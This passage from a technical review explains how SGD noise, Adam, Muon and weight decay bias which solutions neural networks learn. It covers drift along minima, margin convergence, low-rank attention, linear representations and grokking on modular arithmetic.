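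The speed of the drift depends on how quickly $a^2-b^2$ shrinks. For this loss, each step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-4\eta^2x^2(y-abx)^2$, which on the hyperbola shrinks it by a fraction $4\eta^2$ on average. With their step size of 0.01 and one example per minibatch, this is 0.04 per cent per step. A run at $a=2$, $b=0.5$ would typically reach $a\approx1.38$ after 2,500 steps and $a\approx1.02$ after 10,000. Distance from the hyperbola shrinks much faster, by about 4 per cent per step near $a=b=1$.

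In more dimensions, the noise can have different variances $\lambda_i$ in different directions. Suppose $P_1$ stretches direction $i$ by $a_i$, so that $P_2$ must stretch it by $1/a_i$. For $d$ dimensions with an average noise variance of one, the expected squared gradient is

$$4d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(a_i^2+\frac{\lambda_i}{a_i^2}\Big).$$

The first term comes from the second layer's gradient, which grows with the size of the signal that layer receives. The other comes from the first layer's gradient, which contains the noise that $P_2$ passes back. In a noisy direction, a smaller $P_2$ reduces the total even though $P_1$ has to grow. The minimum is at $a_i^4=\lambda_i$, so the singular values of $P_1$ are the fourth roots of the noise variances. For example, variances of 1.6 and 0.4 give singular values of 1.12 and 0.80. The expected squared gradient is only 5 per cent lower than at the zero-weight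 solution, but the two solutions have equal loss, so the loss does not offset this advantage.

Arditi and colleagues tested the equal-noise case with 16 random seeds, 16 dimensions and 2 million steps. Under the theory, every singular value should then be 1, so $P_1$ can be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. $P_1$ was close to orthogonal in all 16 runs. In five runs with unequal noise, the learned singular values closely followed the fourth-root law. The entropic loss does not determine the orientation of the hidden vectors in this case either, because rotating the output of $P_1$ and undoing the rotation in $P_2$ does not change the expected squared gradient.

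When the noise is unequal, weight decay only pulls each singular value towards 1. It does not produce the zero-weight solution, even though it penalises $W_1$ and $W_2$ directly and did bring $P_1$ close to the identity when the noise was equal. If the decay penalty is $\gamma$ times the sum of squared weights and $\gamma=\eta d/B$, the predicted values for the example are 1.09 and 0.88. A stronger penalty brings them closer to 1, but no finite penalty makes them equal to 1. The trained networks also matched these predictions.

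### More layers, and factored layers

For a network of three or more layers, the theory predicts that the noise pattern appears only in the first and last layers, and that every layer in between has equal singular values. For noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, it makes the following predictions.

| Network | Layer | Singular value, noisier direction | Singular value, quieter direction |
|---|---|---|---|
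| Two layers | First | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| | Last | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Three layers | First | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| | Middle | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | Last | 0.90 | 1.27 |

The first layer stretches the hidden vectors according to the noise, the middle layers rotate and rescale them, and the last layer undoes the stretching. The hidden vectors therefore have the same geometry at every layer, apart from orientation and overall size. Six runs at each network depth from three to five agreed with this pattern.

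Ziyin and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They consider two deep linear networks that receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs and minimise the entropic loss, without weight decay and with a vanishingly small step size. Every hidden layer of one network then matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale. Weight decay without noise does not produce such a match. They also found that the layers of two vision transformers of different sizes resembled each other, though far from perfectly. This is consistent with the theorem, but similar training data could also explain it.

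Arditi and colleagues next replaced each matrix $W$ with a product of two trainable matrices, $W=AB$. The network can represent the same functions, but the gradient for $A$ now contains $B$ as a factor, and vice versa. If all the factors are zero, every example's gradient is zero, so the fluctuations disappear. No other best solution has this property. The theory therefore predicts that the weights will collapse to zero even without weight decay, and they did in all the runs, with equal and unequal noise. The unfactored networks, which started from the same maps, kept nonzero weights.

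A version with ReLU behaved the same way. Each block adds $A\,\text{ReLU}(Bh)$ to its input $h$, much like a simple feed-forward layer in a transformer. After training, the combined contribution of the two blocks was about 0.3 per cent of the input's size. In comparable networks with one matrix per block it was 80 to 87 per cent, although all of them copied their input with an error below 1 per cent. The way a layer is parameterized can therefore determine whether the trained network uses it. The task is special, however, because the layers don't need to compute anything, unlike those of a language model.

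Even in the linear network, the learned first layer deviates from the predicted one if the inputs also have unequal variances and their main directions lie at 45 degrees to those of the noise. A smaller learning rate did not remove the discrepancy, and more unequal variances made it larger. Arditi and colleagues do not know in general when minimising the entropic loss predicts where SGD ends.

### Flat minima

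An older theory holds that SGD tends to end in flat minima, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights change, and that these generalise better than sharp ones. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. Barrett and Dherin present their penalty as a mechanism for this tendency, since shallower paths should lead to flatter places. In their experiments on small image classifiers, larger learning rates led to flatter solutions with lower test error. They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which improved a network's test accuracy. (Others have matched SGD's performance using this penalty and no minibatch noise.)

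The theory has been proved for certain kinds of noise. One is label noise, which means random errors added to the training targets. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) summarises earlier work showing that, once the loss is small, SGD with label noise drifts along the set of best solutions towards those where the trace of the Hessian is lowest.

The standard objection is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. In the one-dimensional copying network, the trace is $2(a^2+b^2)$ on the hyperbola. It is 4 at $a=b=1$ and about 200 at $a=10$, $b=0.1$, although both networks give the same output for every input and so generalise equally well. Ziyin and colleagues prove more generally that if a loss has a rescaling symmetry of this kind, then, apart from degenerate cases, rescaling any minimum can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing the loss.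 Sharpness alone therefore cannot explain why one function generalises better than another.

This objection is weaker against the claim that SGD ends at flat settings of the weights. SGD's steps and the Hessian both depend on how the network is parameterized, so sharpness could still predict which of several equivalent settings training reaches. But the copying experiment counts against that claim too. Its flattest solutions have singular values of 1 whatever the noise. With noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the predicted solution has singular values of 1.12 and 0.80, and the trace of its Hessian is about 7 per cent higher. Ziyin and colleagues show that in two-layer linear networks, sufficiently unequal noise can make the selected solution arbitrarily sharp. They conclude that SGD "has no inherent preference for flatter minima", and add that this could be a particular problem for language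 models because some tokens are much easier to predict than others.

Noise can also affect which solution SGD reaches when the solutions compute different functions. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) studies linear regression with more coefficients than examples, so many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. Each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. In this model, gradient flow finds sparser solutions, with fewer large coefficients, when the weights start smaller. Pesme and colleagues prove that minibatch noise has the same effect as starting with smaller weights. The effective starting size falls exponentially with the step size and with the loss summed over the run, so slower convergence gives a sparser solution. In a test with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, of which only five were truly nonzero, SGD generalised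 better than gradient descent.

### Collapse into simpler subnetworks

In all these cases, the noise selects among solutions that fit the data equally well. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes a stronger effect, in which noise makes a network simpler even when this raises the training loss. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients, so SGD keeps them identical. Likewise, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, its gradients are zero and its weights stay at zero. Chen and colleagues use the term invariant sets for regions of weight space like these, which SGD cannot leave once it enters. Inside an invariant set, the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

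Noise can pull the weights towards an invariant set because the noise weakens as the weights approach it. For example, each step might multiply a weight near zero by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean over many runs grows. But one step of each kind together multiply the weight by 0.9, so after 100 steps the typical weight has shrunk to about half a per cent of its starting size. In the same way, gradient noise can hold weights at a saddle point that gradient descent without noise would leave.

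Chen and colleagues show that the two-layer linear network of the previous section, when trained with a particular form of gradient noise of amplitude $\zeta$, never learns a component whose strength is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. Without noise, it would learn such a component, but later than the stronger ones. If $\eta\zeta^2=3$ in the earlier example, with components of strength 4 and 1, the threshold is 1.5, so the network learns the strong component while the noise pushes the weak one towards zero. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth then lowers the threshold to 0.15 and lets the weak component grow, but it takes longer to appear because it starts from much closer to zero.

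Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and larger learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. Training longer at a high learning rate also left fewer distinct neurons, and it raised the test accuracy after a later cut in the rate. These results fit the theory but do not show that the collapse caused the improvement. The noise in the theory depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should have strengthened the collapse, but the measured effect of batch size was not that simple. The researchers left transformers out, although they expect much of the theory to apply to them.

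### Adam and unfinished training

These results change for Adam, because the balance between layers depends on the update rule. When Adam's step reduces to the sign of the gradient, $|a|$ and $|b|$ in the two-weight example grow or shrink by the same amount, so in the limit of small steps $|a|-|b|$ stays constant instead of $a^2-b^2$. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeats the backward error analysis and finds a correction that involves the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the sum of their squares. Depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training, the correction either penalises this sum or, more typically, makes it harder to reduce.

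Li and colleagues follow Adam for longer and include gradient noise. In the label-noise setting, they prove that Adam drifts towards solutions with a small sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD minimises the sum of the entries themselves. This difference can change which function the network learns. Suppose a regression has two perfect solutions, with coefficients $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, and each coefficient is a product of two weights. For inputs of equal variance, the sum that SGD minimises is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1 for both solutions. The sum that Adam reduces is proportional to the sum of their square roots, which is 1 for the first solution and 1.41 for the second, so Adam ends at the first, sparse solution. In their experiments on sparse regression, Adam needed less data than SGD to recover the right coefficients.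 Adam had no such advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the right answer has low rank but is not sparse along the axes.

The dependence on axes could also matter for a model's hidden vectors. As the copying experiment showed, the entropic loss for plain SGD does not favour any orientation of these vectors. Ziyin and colleagues point out that a separate learning rate for each weight, as in Adam, would generally make the entropic loss depend on their orientation. However, their theorem assumes that these learning rates are fixed, while Adam keeps changing them.

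Language models pose a further difficulty because their training may end long before gradient noise has determined which solution they reach. According to Li and colleagues, SGD and Adam need roughly $1/\eta$ steps to reach the set of best solutions and then about $1/\eta^2$ steps to move along it. With $\eta=0.0003$, $1/\eta^2$ is about 11 million, and pretraining runs usually end sooner, though the exact number of steps needed also depends on the loss. A language model's loss is typically still falling when training stops, so theorems about where training finally settles do not describe it. The formula for $a^2-b^2$ still applies, because it holds at every step and not only near a minimum. Under plain SGD, the balance between matrices that act only through their product would therefore shift slowly throughout training.

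Experiments on models that see each example only once, as language models mostly do, suggest that noise has little influence on what they learn. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) reports that noisier SGD gave no advantage in this setting. When the experimenters lowered the noise partway through a run, its loss soon followed the curve of a run that had been less noisy from the start, and models trained with different amounts of noise learned similar functions. These models may still have differed in their internal structure. Arditi and colleagues' networks also saw only fresh data and all learned to copy their input, but the noise determined how they divided the work between their layers.

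## Theory: the norm each optimiser favours, and what weight decay adds

The noise theorems compare solutions at which the loss has reached its minimum. With the logarithmic loss used in language models, the weights may keep growing without reaching such a solution. In that case, the weights settle only in direction, and that direction depends on how the optimiser measures the size of a step.

### Steepest descent under three norms

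Plain SGD, Adam and Muon all follow one recipe, apart from their running averages: among all steps of a given size, take the one that lowers the loss fastest. They differ in what counts as size. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, write the recipe as a choice of the step $\Delta W$ that minimises

$$\langle G,\Delta W\rangle+\frac c2\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

Here $\langle G,\Delta W\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, which estimates the change in the loss, $c$ is a constant, and $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm, a measure of size. If the norm is Euclidean (the root of the sum of squared entries), the best step points along $-G$, as in plain SGD. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, the best step is a multiple of $-\text{sign}(G)$, which is Adam without averaging. If it is the largest singular value, the best step is a multiple of $-UV^\top$, as in Muon. (Bernstein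 and Newhouse derive this last case for an older optimiser, Shampoo, which makes the same update once its accumulated averages are switched off.)

The table shows the estimated drop in the loss from each rule's step when the step is scaled to size one under each norm. The gradient is the 2-by-2 matrix from the worked example, with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$.

| Direction of the step | Euclidean norm 1 | Largest entry 1 | Largest singular value 1 |
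|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 4.47 | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| Adam, no averaging | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| Muon, exact | 4.24 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Each rule does best in the column for the norm it favours. The full formula multiplies the step by a measure of the gradient's overall size, a factor that Adam and Muon leave out.

One reason to measure a hidden matrix's step by its largest singular value is that this value limits how much the step can change the layer's output for an input of given length. For a linear predictor with squared error, Bernstein and Newhouse derive an upper bound on the loss after a step, and the orthogonalised step minimises that bound. They recommend a different norm for embedding matrices, which work as lookup tables.

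### Margins on separable data

Suppose a classifier gives an input with features $x$ the score $w\cdot x$, and predicts the label $y=1$ for positive scores and $y=-1$ for negative ones. The training data are separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Doubling such a $w$ always lowers the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ per example, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction alone determines the predictions. The margin of a direction is the score of the worst-placed training example, relative to the size of the weights:

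$$\gamma(w)=\frac{\min_i\,y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|}.$$

As the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, standard theorems guarantee that linear classifiers with large margins generalise well. But the direction with the largest margin depends on the norm.

Suppose the only training example has features $(2,1)$ and label 1, so that the score is $2w_1+w_2$. Among weight vectors of Euclidean length one, $(0.89,0.45)$ has the largest margin, 2.24, and weights the features 2 to 1. If the limit of one applies instead to the largest coordinate in absolute value, $(1,1)$ has the largest margin, 3, and weights them equally. Starting from zero, gradient descent and sign descent move in these two directions respectively at every step, because the gradient is always a negative multiple of $(2,1)$. Both classifiers label the training example correctly, but they classify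 a new input with features $(1,-1.5)$ differently. The weights $(2,1)$ give it a score of 0.5, and the weights $(1,1)$ give it a score of −0.5.

Muon would also end at 2 to 1 here, since the largest singular value of a single row is its Euclidean length. Its solution differs when the weights form a matrix. Suppose the one example is the matrix $G$ from the table and the score is $\langle W,G\rangle$. The largest-margin solution is then a multiple of $G$ under the Euclidean norm (effective rank 1.89), of the all-ones matrix under the largest-entry norm (effective rank 1), and of the identity under the spectral norm, which Muon favours (effective rank 2).

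The optimiser takes far longer to converge to its final direction when there are many examples. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that gradient descent converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction on every linearly separable dataset. For almost all such datasets, the distance from that direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

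*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to the direction with the largest margin under the largest-coordinate norm, and that it does so in polynomial time if the learning rate falls more slowly than $1/t$. The proof assumes that gradients are computed on all the data and that the small constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator is zero.

If $\epsilon$ is positive, the gradients eventually become so much smaller than $\epsilon$ that the denominator is nearly constant. Adam's steps are then proportional to the gradient, and the final direction is the Euclidean one. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show that when the learning rate falls as $t^{-a}$, with $a$ between 1/3 and 1, the steps become gradient-like after a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)^{1/(1-a)}$. The classifier still has nearly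 the largest possible largest-coordinate margin at that point. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and $a=1/2$, the formula gives 339 steps times an unknown constant. The time to reach a fixed Euclidean target that no largest-coordinate solution can reach grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, here a power of 100 million. The classifier turns this slowly because its weight vector is already long, and the distance it travels from then on grows only logarithmically with the sum of the learning rates. For small $\epsilon$, the theorem with $\epsilon=0$ therefore describes Adam better over realistic times, even though it gives the wrong final direction.

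Batch size can also change which solution an optimiser reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the Euclidean solution. Adam's denominator then averages the squared gradients of single examples and no longer matches the size of the full gradient, so the step no longer reduces to the gradient's sign. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, reaches the largest-coordinate solution at every batch size.

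### From linear classifiers to networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend these results to nonlinear networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. For two layers with a squared ReLU between them, $L$ is 3. They prove that if the direction of the weights converges and its margin is positive, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin under the optimiser's norm. Such a limit is called a KKT point. It need not be the best solution, and there may be several. The norm is Euclidean for gradient descent with momentum, the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam, and the largest singular value of any weight matrix for Muon. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam the remaining parameters, the norm is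 the larger of Muon's norm on the matrices and Adam's norm on the rest, weighted by the ratio of their learning rates.

The proof needs infinitesimal steps, full-data gradients, a decaying learning rate, exact orthogonalisation and $\epsilon=0$. It covers ordinary ReLU networks only under an extra condition, which the paper's own ReLU runs seemed to violate. It does not cover standard transformers, because softmax attention is not homogeneous.

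Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on 2,048 images to tell even digits from odd ones, until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent achieved the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and Signum the largest margins under the largest-coordinate norm, and Muon the largest under its own norm. The ordering was the same with ReLU, so the pattern may hold beyond the cases the proof covers.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) analyses a small transformer, with one attention layer followed by a linear layer, trained by gradient descent to decide whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of switches between the letters, which is equivalent to checking whether the first and last letters match. The attention layer's weights grow quickly at first and make the two kinds of string separable. They then hardly change while the linear layer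 slowly approaches the maximum-margin direction. In this model, the margin theorem therefore describes how the linear layer uses features that attention formed much earlier in training.

Pretraining is a poor match for all these theorems, which describe very long training on separable data. A model that reread the same text many times could in principle separate it, because most long contexts occur only once. If the model reads each passage only once, it has to predict text it has not seen, where several next tokens are often plausible, and more extreme predictions eventually increase its loss. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) treats next-token prediction separately from ordinary classification, but it also concentrates on models large enough to reach the lowest possible training loss. The description of single steps still applies to pretraining,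 because it holds at any stage of training.

### Simple and rich features

In the example with features $(2,1)$, sign descent gives the weaker feature as much weight as the stronger one. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect in a ReLU network. The data have two informative coordinates. Examples with label −1 form one cluster on the negative side of the first axis, and examples with label 1 form two on the positive side, one above the axis and one below it. In one setting, the centres are $(-0.375,0)$, $(0.225,0.3)$ and $(0.225,-0.3)$. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates.

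The network has one hidden layer and fixed output weights of 1 or −1. Vasudeva and colleagues assume infinite data, a simplified linear loss and clusters that are far enough apart. They prove that gradient flow then turns every neuron towards the first axis, so the network predicts the sign of $x_1$. A neuron near that axis responds to both positive clusters, whose contributions to the gradient almost cancel along the second coordinate. Sign descent takes a full-size step along that coordinate even when the remainder is small. Neurons with positive output weights therefore end up pointing along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, and the network predicts the sign of $3x_1+|x_2|$. It assigns the point $(-0.05,0.3)$ to the positive class, whereas the gradient-flow network assigns it to the negative class.

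The bent boundary has a provably lower test error under certain conditions on the clusters, but the gain is small. With 5,000 training examples and ordinary logistic loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. The differences were much larger when a misleading shortcut was available:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch that predicts the label in training; patch colours swapped at test, accuracy | 66.6% | 86.0% |
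| Digit above a vehicle photo, with the digit a 95% reliable shortcut; accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same networks with the last layer refitted on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Synthetic Boolean task, correlation of refitted output with the complex feature | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The refitted networks are the most informative about internal structure. Even the SGD network represented a good deal of information about the vehicles, although its original output layer hardly used that information. The Adam network represented more. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on two other image benchmarks and two text benchmarks. Vasudeva and colleagues do not claim that richer features are always better, since a preference for simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

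These results seem to conflict with the label-noise theorem, under which Adam ends at sparser solutions than SGD, but the two concern different settings. The theorem describes the noisy drift of a factored regression model after it has fitted the data. In these results, the weights move without noise and the effect appears while the network is still learning. A claim that Adam favours few features or many is therefore unsafe unless it specifies the loss, the parameterization and the stage of training.

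### Weight decay on a product of matrices

Weight decay makes norms relevant even without separable data, because it stops the weights from growing forever. If Adam moves a weight by $\eta$ at every step and the decay removes $\eta\lambda|w|$, the two balance at $|w|=1/\lambda$, which is 10 at the common setting $\lambda=0.1$. Xie and Li proved in 2024, in work that Gronich and Vardi summarise, that any point AdamW converges to satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the size of the largest weight.

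Weight decay has a further effect on matrices that act only through their product. In the simplest case, the output depends on the product $ab$ of two numbers. The penalty $\frac\lambda2(a^2+b^2)$ is at least $\lambda|ab|$, with equality when $a$ and $b$ have the same size. Making the sizes equal need not change the product, so the effective penalty is proportional to $|ab|$ rather than $(ab)^2$.

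Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, apply the same argument to $W=AB^\top$. Let $W=USV^\top$ be its singular value decomposition, with singular values $s_i$. With $\|\cdot\|$ for the Euclidean norm,

$$\sum_i s_i=\operatorname{tr}(U^\top AB^\top V)\le\|A\|\,\|B\|\le\tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds for any two numbers. Both become equalities if $A=U\sqrt S$ and $B=V\sqrt S$. The lowest penalty for a given product is therefore $\lambda\sum_i s_i$, which is $\lambda$ times the product's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values).

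This sum favours low rank because its gradient with respect to a singular value stays at $\lambda$ however small the value becomes. Decay on an unfactored matrix adds the penalty $\frac\lambda2\sum_i s_i^2$, whose gradient shrinks with the value. In the two-layer network with components of strength 4 and 1, a decay of $\lambda=1.5$ subtracts 1.5 from each strength and stops at zero, leaving 2.5 and 0. The same decay on an unfactored matrix would keep both components, at 1.6 and 0.4.

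The effect can appear before training ends. Decay adds $-\lambda a$ and $-\lambda b$ to the equations for the two weights, so $a^2-b^2$, which gradient flow otherwise conserves, shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Kobayashi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for matrices, that the penalty approaches the nuclear norm exponentially fast as long as the weights stay bounded. For AdamW, they need simplifying assumptions to show that its final solutions match those of the penalised loss.

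In an attention head, the argument applies to the query-key product and to the product of the value and output matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, varying only the decay on the attention weights. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95 per cent of their sum. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both products, and the usual value of 0.1 gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) changed little. With a decay of 0.1 on the feed-forward layers, it was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

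They also found that matching rows of the query and key matrices in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had nearly equal lengths, as the theory predicts. This supports the balancing step of the argument, but balanced matrices can still have a high-rank product.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that stronger decay lowers rank, but did not find a strong effect at the default decay of 0.1. In its OLMo-2 models, which had about a billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, both the query-key and value-output products were nearly full-rank at that setting. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-output product close to full rank. The theory does not predict this difference between the products. It does allow for high rank at the default setting, because decay removes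 a direction only if it is stronger than the loss's pull towards keeping that direction.

Han and colleagues also found that stronger decay usually let simple linear classifiers predict the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from the model's activations. Why such properties are linearly readable at all is a separate question, and one proposed answer again involves margins.

### Why concepts might become directions

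In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model each next token as a combination of binary concepts, such as male/female and royal/non-royal. The context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the others open. The network assigns a vector $f$ to the context and a vector $g$ to each token, and a token's probability is proportional to $e^{f\cdot g}$. A concept is linear if changing it always moves the token vector in the same direction, so that "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman".

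Part of their explanation does not involve the optimiser. Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts, and the network has learned the correct odds. Then in any context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal those of "man" against "woman". The log odds of "king" against "queen" are $f\cdot(g_{\text{king}}-g_{\text{queen}})$, so $g_{\text{king}}-g_{\text{queen}}$ and $g_{\text{man}}-g_{\text{woman}}$ must have the same dot product with every such $f$. They can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these $f$.

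Gradient descent matters when a context settles the gender. The wrong word should then have a probability of zero, which the softmax can only approach as the dot product grows ever larger. Next-token prediction therefore contains a separable classification problem, in which the difference vector acts as the weights and the contexts are the examples. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent turns the difference vector towards the maximum-margin direction. That direction depends only on the contexts, so it is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". Jiang and colleagues also prove that when $f$ and $g$ are trained together, the difference between male and female contexts turns towards the same direction, if the vectors start perpendicular and equally long.

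The proof covers only this subproblem, with an exponential loss, unlimited training and probabilities of exactly zero. It also assumes that every combination of concepts has its own token and that each context's vector can be adjusted freely. In a language model, the layers compute $f$ with shared weights, and few contexts rule out a word completely.

The choice of norm may matter less here than in the classification examples, because the differences are parallel as long as the optimiser finds the same direction for every pair of words, whichever direction that is. In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained with SGD and found average cosine similarities of at least 0.97 between difference vectors for the same concept (parallel vectors have a similarity of 1). Adam produced a similar pattern. In Llama 2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions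 of a sentence aligned better with the matching difference between tokens than with unrelated concepts, though much less closely than in the simulations. This agrees with the theory, but any optimiser that learns the odds in the training text could produce some of the same alignment.

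## Small-network experiments: which of several possible solutions is learned

A network that fits its training data may have memorised it or learned a rule that also covers new cases. In a small enough network, researchers can find out which. The standard example is modular addition. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 96 and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) trained small transformers on 40 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

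A transformer usually fits its training questions quickly, while its accuracy on held-out questions stays near zero. Much later, that accuracy climbs to almost 100 per cent. Power and colleagues discovered this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a transformer on division modulo 97. It reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training questions in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to reach it on the held-out questions.

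### Adding on a circle

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues took apart a transformer that had grokked modular addition and found a circuit based on trigonometry. The idea is to place each number on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. The number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/97$ for some whole number $k$, and the network stores the point's coordinates, $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$. From the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ it can compute those of their sum:

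$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With $k=1$, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, only 0.002 below the right one. Adding the scores from another circle with $k=20$ increases the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one to 0.07, and more circles increase it further.

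Researchers call this method the clock. In an alternative, the pizza, the network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average points along half the required angle (or in the opposite direction), and a nonlinear layer then has to double the angle. The factor in front makes the result depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. With $k=1$, $a=0$ and $b=48$, the factor is only 0.016, so this circle contributes almost nothing and the answer has to come from the others. The clock method doesn't have this weakness. Both methods can answer every question correctly, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

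The circuit forms gradually, even though test accuracy jumps. In the run on division, Sheppard and colleagues saw faint versions of the final, regular activation patterns well before the jump, much as Nanda and colleagues had reported for addition.

### Why the network switches

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation that Wang describes as an efficiency trade-off between memorising and generalising circuits. As a simplified example of such a trade-off, suppose that a network contains one circuit of each kind, and that their contributions to the right answer's lead add up to a margin $m$. With two possible answers, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which falls at the rate $1/(1+e^m)$ as the margin grows. Weight decay also penalises each circuit, because its effect on a product of weights is like a penalty proportional to the product. Let this penalty be 0.05 per unit of margin for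 the memorising circuit and 0.01 for the generalising one. The penalty for memorising is likely to be larger when there are many training examples, since the network has to store each of them, whereas a rule covers any number.

On its own, the memorising circuit stops growing at a margin of 2.94, where the gain from more margin has fallen to 0.05, the same as the weight-decay penalty for adding it. The generalising circuit can add margin for a penalty of only 0.01, so it grows until the total margin reaches 4.60. The gain from more margin is then only 0.01, which is less than the memorising circuit's penalty, so weight decay shrinks that circuit away.

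This calculation explains why a network might switch solutions, but not why it memorises first. For memorisation to come first, the generalising circuit has to develop more slowly, perhaps because its embedding, attention and output weights become useful only once they are compatible with one another. Weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking. Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks grokked without it, and even while their weights were growing.

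### How the optimiser changes the delay

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares plain SGD with AdamW on modular addition, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 for both. AdamW grokked in all three runs, but SGD did not fit even the training questions and was still near chance after 20,000 steps. These settings may explain much of SGD's failure. At this learning rate, the decay shrinks a weight to 37 per cent of its size in 1,000 steps unless the gradient opposes it. AdamW's steps can keep a weight at size 1 however small its gradient is, whereas SGD's steps shrink with the gradient. The experiment did not test momentum or other learning rates.

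Networks usually grok sooner with Muon than with AdamW. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) reports grokking after an average of 103 epochs (passes through the training data) with Muon and 153 with AdamW, over seven tasks. Wang then separated two parts of Muon's update, the orthogonalisation and a scale factor that depends on the matrix's shape. The table gives average step counts over five runs.

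| Optimiser for the hidden matrices | First reaches 95% test accuracy | Stays above 95% from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Muon without the scale factor | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Muon without orthogonalisation | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

The advantage therefore comes from orthogonalisation, but it does not hold for every task. On subtraction, full Muon was slower than AdamW (8,925 steps against 5,850), and one of its five runs did not grok.

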